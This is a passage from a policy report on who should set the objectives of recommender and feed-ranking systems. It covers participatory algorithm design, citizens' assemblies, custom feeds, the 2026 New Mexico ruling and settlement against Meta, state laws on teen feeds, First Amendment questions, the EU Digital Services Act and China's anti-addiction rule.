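| Donors, 11 | Shelter, kitchen, pantry | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | | 92 | 119 | 89 |

If only first choices counted, the food would go to the pantry because of the staff's 46 votes. Under the Borda rule, it goes to the kitchen, which no group ranked last.

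The researchers tested the finished algorithm in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The Gini index of inequality, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. Donations went to poorer areas, and the median journey shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation doesn't show whether organisations would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have made the trips.

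The votes determined the ranking, but a dispatcher at the charity made the final choice after the software showed them the top 12 recipients. Almost all the participants liked this, because a person might know things that weren't in the software's data.

Influence was also uneven, as each staff member had about 15 votes, five times as many as the representative of a recipient organisation. The people who ate the food had no votes, and the staff of shelters and pantries represented their interests instead. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them.

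Ranking a feed this way would be harder. The method handled eight to ten factors and took about five seconds per donation, which is too slow for a feed that must rank far more items each time someone opens the app. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests Borda voting as one way to govern AI systems that many people help build, but its researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

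Having people vote on a few settings in advance would be more practical. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), participants in a budgeting process vote online on how much of the money should follow individual votes and how much should follow shared goals, such as particular kinds of impact. They also set the relative weight of each goal, and the algorithm then allocates the budget.

### Assemblies and public broadcasters

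In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Ovadya proposed that platforms hand contested policy questions to citizens' assemblies, chosen by lottery to resemble the affected population. Members would hear from experts and interested parties, deliberate and make recommendations. The platform would pay them and commit in advance to how it would respond. Meta's forums use much of this method but without the advance commitment, and no platform is known to have given an assembly power over its ranking objective.

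An assembly could say how much usage a platform should be willing to lose to show people more posts they call worthwhile. Engineers could then translate the answer into weights and a launch rule, since an assembly could not sensibly decide whether a reply should be worth 13.5 points.

Random selection doesn't guarantee every group a voice. If a group makes up 2% of the population, an assembly of 100 people has a 13% chance of including none of its members. Even with the expected two members, the group could lose every vote 98 to 2. Organisers would have to reserve time or seats for people whom a feed is likely to harm, and then defend their choice of groups.

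Public-service broadcasters already rank for goals other than engagement. Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio company, has ordered stories in its news app by scores its editors give them for criteria including news value and how long the story will stay relevant. Listeners have no vote on the order. ZDF, a German public television broadcaster, measures the diversity of its recommendations as well as how much people watch.

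ZDF also has a Television Council of 60 people from political bodies, churches, trade unions, employers' associations and other groups. The council adopts programme guidelines that management must follow, but ZDF's own staff design the recommender. The council can therefore represent people who never watch ZDF, who would have no representative at a commercial platform. However, politicians can gain too much influence over such councils. In 2014 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state had too many seats on ZDF's governing bodies, and limited them to a third.

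### Arguments for and against asking more people

The argument from legitimacy is that ranking weights are value judgements, so technical skill gives a company no special claim to set them for everyone. Defenders of company control can answer that investors bear the losses from a bad decision and that unhappy users can leave. The second point is weaker when all of a user's friends are on one platform, and it doesn't apply to non-users.

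Consultation can also supply knowledge that the company lacks. Staff at 412 Food Rescue assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys. After seeing the volunteers' models, one staff member realised she had mostly been hearing from people who complained. Facebook might have learned from earlier consultation how people in Myanmar used the "haha" reaction. Meg Young, a researcher on technology governance, argues that consulting affected communities directs technology towards problems they actually have.

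Participation tends to build trust, but it can also expose disagreement. All the participants in *WeBuildAI* said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty. The participants had volunteered after an email from the charity, so they were probably well disposed towards it.

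Open votes have a poor record on turnout. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its governing documents and promised to accept the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had roughly a billion users, so a binding result would have required about 300 million voters, and the company adopted the changes. The 30% threshold made a binding result very unlikely, but without a threshold, less than 0.1% of users would have decided for everyone. Random selection avoids this problem, because a few hundred people can represent the rest reasonably well if those who accept the invitation resemble those who decline.

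*The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when people are consulted repeatedly with no tangible result, and adds that participation is difficult to scale up to whole countries. A company can also capture a consultation without altering the votes, by choosing the question, the experts and the options. This can happen even when an independent university runs the discussion, as in Meta's forums, because participants can only deliberate about what the sponsor puts in front of them.

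Trade secrecy is a less convincing objection than it was. X published its main weights in August 2026. An assembly would need experimental results, such as how much a calmer ranking reduces time spent and hostile content, rather than the weights themselves. Those results are commercially sensitive, but members could agree to keep them confidential.

Speed is a more serious obstacle to consulting outsiders. WeBuildAI took a year, whereas Facebook set the first MSI weights in little over a month. A platform that finds its ranking is spreading calls for violence can't wait for an assembly. But Facebook used MSI for years, so it could have launched a provisional version and held a six-month consultation on the next one. Companies can make emergency changes and small adjustments themselves while giving outsiders a say over the objective, which rarely changes.

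### Letting users choose who ranks for them

Choice among feeds avoids most of these difficulties, because nobody has to agree. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between voice, which is trying to change an organisation, and exit, which is leaving it. Assemblies and votes give users a voice, while custom feeds let them exit one ranking for another without losing the friends and followers they would lose by leaving the platform.

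In 2023, the social network Bluesky began letting anyone with the necessary skills, or a tool that does the programming, create a feed and choose its rule. One feed might show only photographs of birds, newest first, and another the posts most popular with the user's friends. When someone opens a feed, Bluesky's app gets a list of posts from the creator's server, then fetches and displays them. The creator's rule determines their order. Users can decide whether to subscribe, but they have no vote on the rule. Bluesky still controls its own moderation and the feeds new users see first, which most people will probably keep.

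Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed something similar for the largest platforms in 2020. Under their plan, independent companies would supply "middleware", software that sits between a platform and its users and ranks or filters content for them. Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, identified several difficulties in 2021. A middleware company would need a source of income, and if it relied on advertising, it would have the same reason as the platforms to rank by engagement. It would also have to pay for reviewing content in many languages. To rank posts by a user's friends, it would need data the friends had never agreed to share with it.

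Choice among feeds mainly helps the person choosing. A teacher who is the subject of a false rumour can pick a feed that leaves it out, but the pupils will still see it in theirs. Some pupils might switch to feeds that exclude gossip, but those who enjoy gossip and pass it on are the least likely to, so the rumour may reach almost as many people. Someone could also create a feed devoted to rumours. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from readers' stated wishes had the same weakness, since it mainly spared readers the attacks on their own side.

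People outside the feed could still benefit indirectly if audiences spread out over many feeds with different rules, because creators would gain less from writing angry posts to suit a single formula. No one has tested whether this happens, and it would require many people to leave the default feed. A platform would need a limit that applies in every feed to protect the teacher more reliably, including feeds whose users would rather not have it.

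## What courts and regulators have changed, and what they left alone

Legislators and courts can set rules for every feed on a platform, including those of users who don't want the rules. In the United States they have acted mainly on behalf of teenagers. The rules can cover the data a recommender system uses, its objective, the interface around the feed, the time people may spend on the service, or what the company must disclose. The table gives an example of each.

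| Part of the system | Example | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Data inputs | California and New York laws against feeds built from a minor's past behaviour | The platform can keep it but has less data to pursue it with |
| Objective | China's 2022 rule against algorithms that induce addiction | The platform may not aim at addiction but can otherwise choose |
| Interface | Hidden like counts and fewer notifications in New Mexico | None |
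| Time limits | Two hours a day in Meta's settlement with American states | None, but there is less time to gain |
| Disclosure and audit | The European Union's duty to explain a ranking's main parameters | None, but outsiders learn more about it |

### The New Mexico ruling

The first phase of the New Mexico trial produced a $375 million verdict against Meta in March 2026. Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance in the state and ordered the company to pay another $567 million.

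A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as the right to reasonably clean air. A nuisance claim can therefore cover harm to people who never use a service, whom the value model leaves out. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Biedscheid relied partly on evidence about schools that lost teaching time to disputes on Instagram, emergency rooms full of children waiting for psychiatric beds, and police investigating sexual extortion.

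Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory. It argued that a court could order a factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but could not close it or obstruct production. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme. Biedscheid cut it to five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies shared responsibility. Meta said it would appeal, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta's other obligations also last five years, and that period pauses during appeals if Meta posts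 a bond.

Biedscheid ordered three changes that bear on how much teenagers in New Mexico use Facebook and Instagram:

- Meta must limit each user under 18 to 90 hours a month across the two apps.
- It must stop push notifications to them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, apart from messages from their contacts and urgent alerts.
- It must hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees to show them.

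The 90-hour monthly cap allows about three hours a day. Someone who spends 46 minutes a day on Instagram, the average Meta projected for 2026 in its 2022 document, uses 23 hours a month and would never reach the cap. It would affect the heaviest users, such as the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook, who spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or 145 hours in a 30-day month. A teenager could spend 290 minutes a day there for 18 days before being locked out, and could then switch to TikTok. The cap also would not change what Meta's ranking shows during the 90 hours.

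### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

Biedscheid found that Meta's recommendation algorithms maximize engagement for teenagers as well as adults. He cited an internal June 2023 presentation that described teenagers' ranking as "especially driven by engagement terms". He also found that Meta could have designed its algorithms differently. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, had testified that the company could optimize for educational goals, give more weight to safety and wellbeing, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over longer periods.

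Even so, Biedscheid granted no relief on the design of the algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational" and compared them to putting the factory into receivership. He added that granting them would change how the platforms displayed content, and so would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

He also refused to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, partly for the same legal reasons and partly because Meta's competitors were not in court. Restricting Meta alone could damage its business while teenagers moved to other apps. In his view, rules on features the whole industry uses have to come from legislators or the executive.

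The state could have answered the objection about vagueness by seeking a more specific order. A judge has no way to tell whether a company has complied with an order to "optimize for wellbeing," but could check whether it had removed predicted viewing time from teenagers' rankings or published year-long holdout comparisons like those proposed in *Better Feeds*. Removing predicted viewing time would still face the constitutional objection, because it would change which posts teenagers see. An order to publish the comparisons would leave the ranking to Meta and only require the company to measure its effects.

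The factory comparison is also a weaker reason than it seems for leaving the algorithms alone, because courts do order changes to how things are made. Biedscheid himself cited a 1974 case in which New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the city of Hobbs to improve the sewage effluent that was contaminating local groundwater. Meta's case differs from that one mainly because its product is other people's speech.

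Biedscheid did change what Meta may recommend in one respect, ordering it never to recommend a minor's account to an adult who is not already connected to it. According to an internal document from June 2019, 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. Like the filters in X's code, the order excludes certain candidates however much engagement the model predicts. Compliance is also easy to check, because each forbidden recommendation is a breach.

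Biedscheid's findings are weaker evidence about the ranking itself. He accepted an estimate by an expert, Zachary Ward, that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Ward had analysed a 2023 state survey, adjusted for other factors it recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether social media use caused the concerns or resulted from them, and the estimate covers all social media, not Meta's choice of objective. Meta's experts testified that research had not definitively established that social media causes mental health harms, but Biedscheid found their analysis too restrictive.

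The state had also asked for a child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because the state wanted the monitor to decide both what to measure and what level was acceptable. Instead, he ordered Meta to file a public report on its compliance every six months. He also ordered the company to keep its research data programmes open and to let university review boards, rather than Meta, decide which researchers qualify. This could help outsiders study the feed, although they would still need Meta's cooperation to test a different objective on its users.

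### The settlement with the states

On 26 August, less than ten days into the federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

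Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered a final judgment approving the deal the same day (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026), after questioning the lawyers about the details (Atkins, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, 2026). The agreement took effect on 27 August, and its deadlines run from that date (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). Most of the duties last ten years, and the courts can enforce or modify them (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

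Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day across the two apps and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts and mute notifications at night and during school hours. The daily limit adds up to 60 hours in a 30-day month, a third less than New Mexico's cap, which parents cannot lift.

The settlement requires Meta to offer teenagers an alternative feed that is not personalised. The California Attorney General describes this as a feed without an algorithm that targets them with content meant to keep them scrolling. Teenagers can also turn off autoplay. According to EPIC, a digital privacy group, parents can make either option the default for their child.

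This is more than Biedscheid thought he could order, because a company can agree to terms that a court might have no power to impose. But everyone who does not switch keeps the usual ranking, with the same objective, and few people change such settings, as Meta found when it let users hide like counts. Parents may increase the number who switch, but only if they know about the option and use it. The new feed may also show teenagers more content from untrustworthy sources, as the chronological feed did for adults in the 2020 Facebook experiment.

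Critics have noted similar gaps. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the deal does not address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, who runs the campaign group Tech Justice Law, said it relies too much on parental controls and too little on changing the default algorithms. These objections are reasonable, although a default time limit, unlike the optional feed, protects children whose parents do nothing. Arturo Béjar, who testified at the trial, wanted "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta to achieve a measured improvement. A company can meet a duty to provide a feature even if hardly anyone uses it, as happened with Take a Break.

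An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, data and internal documents, and will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, objected that parents are unlikely to see the underlying data, though JURIST reports that the public will get summaries. The auditor will assess how Meta carries out the settlement, so it has no standard for judging the engagement objective.

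Meta says it will pay about $5 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and together pay the same amount, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap among the companies that must join. If these rivals join, some of Meta's restrictions will also tighten. In *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), NPR interpreted this as a way to limit the competitive damage to Meta if they don't. The condition addresses Biedscheid's worry about restricting Meta alone and gives the states a financial reason to pursue the others.

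The payments alone are unlikely to make Meta stop optimizing for engagement. Spread over ten years, the guaranteed $12 billion is $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The settlement disclaims any admission of liability and does not serve as precedent in states that did not take part. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, therefore read too much into it in arguing that Meta, by asking the court to approve these protections, had admitted that the law can regulate platform design. The agreement does show that Meta considers these changes feasible. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the two sides negotiated for more than two years with help from technical experts.

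### Feeds without a record of past behaviour

California and New York have passed laws that do affect the default feed. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes such a feed as a personalised stream built from a user's past behaviour. The law also sets a default limit of one hour a day on a minor's feed. By 2027, companies must assess whether a user is a minor.

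New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, has a similar rule on feeds and bans notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent consents. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the restrictions take effect 180 days after she issues the final version.

Both laws act on the data that a ranking uses, and leave platforms free to keep the same objective. Suppose that a platform stops using what it knows about each minor and instead scores every post by how the average user responds:

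S(i) = w₁ · p̄₁(i) + w₂ · p̄₂(i) + … + wₙ · p̄ₙ(i)

p̄ₖ(i) is the probability, averaged over all users, that someone takes action k on seeing item i. The weights are the same as before, but the formula no longer depends on the user u, so everyone gets the same order. If the invented probabilities at the start of this report were averages like these, Twitter's 2023 weights would still rank the provocation above the photograph.

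Such a feed would probably hold people's attention less well, as the list of popular titles did in the Netflix model. It would also be less likely to show a teenager a long series of diet videos because they lingered on one. The laws therefore address the feedback loop between a person and their feed, but they still allow platforms to reward whatever provokes most people.

They also restrict some of the alternatives to engagement. A model that predicts which posts a teenager would call worth their time needs data on what that teenager has watched and how they responded. Without a parent's consent, a platform could not use such a model to build a minor's feed, even if the platform no longer optimized for engagement. Both laws allow content that users expressly ask for, such as posts from accounts they follow.

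### Is a ranked feed speech?

The main legal objection to all these rules in the United States is that choosing and ordering posts is a form of expression. A newspaper that decides what goes on its front page is speaking, even if other people wrote the articles. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to allow, remove or demote under its own standards.

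The trade group NetChoice also challenged SB 976. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. Meta brought its own case in November. In its complaint, Meta (2025) argued that the law also burdens users, who come to its services to discuss politics, health and social issues. It quoted California's description of social media as an important tool for communication.

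This is the more sympathetic part of the companies' argument. A gay teenager in a small town may find others like him through a recommended account he would not have known to search for. Biedscheid found that social media helps people in marginalised groups form communities when they have none nearby.

On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the contested parts of SB 976 while the case continues. He held that Meta, TikTok and YouTube were unlikely to win their First Amendment challenge. According to Stanciuc, he accepted that content moderation can be expressive, because a decision to ban posts about self-harm reflects a moral view. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to be interested in. For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because its model predicts that they will watch them, and that choice does not reflect its directors' own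 views.

The *Moody* majority had left this question open, saying it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to how users act online, without regard to independent content standards.

Davila's mirror describes the predictions well, but it leaves out the weights, which the companies chose. Still, choosing what to maximize does not necessarily send anyone a message. A supermarket puts sweets beside the till deliberately, but few shoppers would think it was expressing an opinion about sweets. The companies need to show that a feed ranked by engagement communicates something of their own, which is harder than showing that they designed it.

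A company that says its ranking is its own speech strengthens its claim under the First Amendment but weakens its defense under Section 230, which only prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what someone else has posted. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about the death of a ten-year-old girl who had been shown a "blackout challenge" video, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them.

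Biedscheid relied on *Anderson* and similar cases to hold that Section 230 did not shield Meta from the nuisance claim, which concerned its designs and features. He then cited Section 230 as a reason not to change the algorithms. The two positions are compatible, since a court may hold a company responsible for the effects of its design without being able to dictate how it presents other people's posts. But together they mean that Meta has to pay for harms its ranking contributed to and can still use the same ranking.

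Courts also disagree about whether regulating certain design features restricts speech. Biedscheid considered like counts one of the features least connected with content and ordered Meta to hide them. The appeals court in the California case had treated a similar requirement as a restriction on speech. Its decision does not bind New Mexico's courts, but it may help Meta on appeal.

A platform that ranks for civility or common ground is acting on a view of what is worth reading. If Davila's reasoning stands, that would give it a stronger claim to constitutional protection than a platform that ranks by predicted engagement. The same reasoning would make it harder for a state to require platforms to rank for civility, because officials would then be choosing which speech to favour. An American legislature may therefore be able to restrict engagement ranking but not to prescribe what replaces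 it.

### The European Union's duty to reduce risks

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires companies to explain how they rank content, offer an alternative ranking and deal with the risks their systems create. It does not prescribe what those systems should optimize for.

Article 27 requires most online platforms that use recommender systems to describe the main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but it does not have to include any numerical weights.

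The other three apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires these services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had made this option too hard to find and keep. It ordered the company to make the choice easy to reach and to stop switching users back to the profiled feed. As with the American settlement, the alternative affects only people who choose it.

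Articles 34 and 35 come closest to regulating the objective. At least once a year, the largest services must assess the systemic risks from their design and operation, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and take reasonable and effective measures against them, which may include testing and changing the recommender. The European Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. At Meta's 2025 revenue, that would be about $12 billion, the same as the guaranteed part of the American settlement.

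Under Recital 90, part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, companies should also test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks. Where appropriate, they should involve independent experts, civil society organisations, and representatives of users and of other groups the service may affect, which could include teachers who never open the app. However, recitals guide interpretation and create no duties of their own, and the companies decide whom to invite.

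In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. It said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these might harm users' wellbeing, and suggested that the company phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. Preliminary findings do not establish a breach, because the company can respond before any decision.

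The Commission had already opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024, partly over concerns that the algorithms and design of Facebook and Instagram might encourage addictive behaviour in children and draw them into "rabbit holes" of similar content.

The TikTok findings go further than the New Mexico ruling because under them the company may have to change the recommender itself. But an instruction to "adapt" it lets TikTok choose the new objective. The company could add a penalty for long sessions at night and otherwise continue to maximize engagement. Regulators would need evidence of the effects to judge whether that was enough, and the company would have to collect most of it. This arrangement avoids having officials write a ranking formula, but it works only if regulators can tell an effective change from a cosmetic one.

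The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that would cover addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it became law. As consumer law, the act could also apply to services too small for Articles 34 and 35.

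### China's rule against inducing addiction

China has regulated the objective more directly. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies, took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 forbids companies from setting up algorithmic models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Companies must also regularly review how their algorithms work and what they produce. Other articles require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to target them.

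A ban on inducing addiction is hard to apply to a ranking formula. A model trained to predict minutes watched has no term for addiction and does not separate the minutes users wanted to spend from those they regret. A regulator would have to decide how much compulsive use is too much and how far the ranking caused it. Experts in the American trials disagreed on both questions. The fine for breaking Article 8 is also small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), although the authorities can order a company to suspend updates to its service.

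The same rules tell companies to promote "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", phrases the government uses for content it approves of. A state that can forbid one objective can also impose another, and the First Amendment argument is meant to guard against this danger. The Digital Services Act reduces the danger by leaving the choice of objective to companies and holding them responsible for its risks, so it does not ensure that they will choose a different one.
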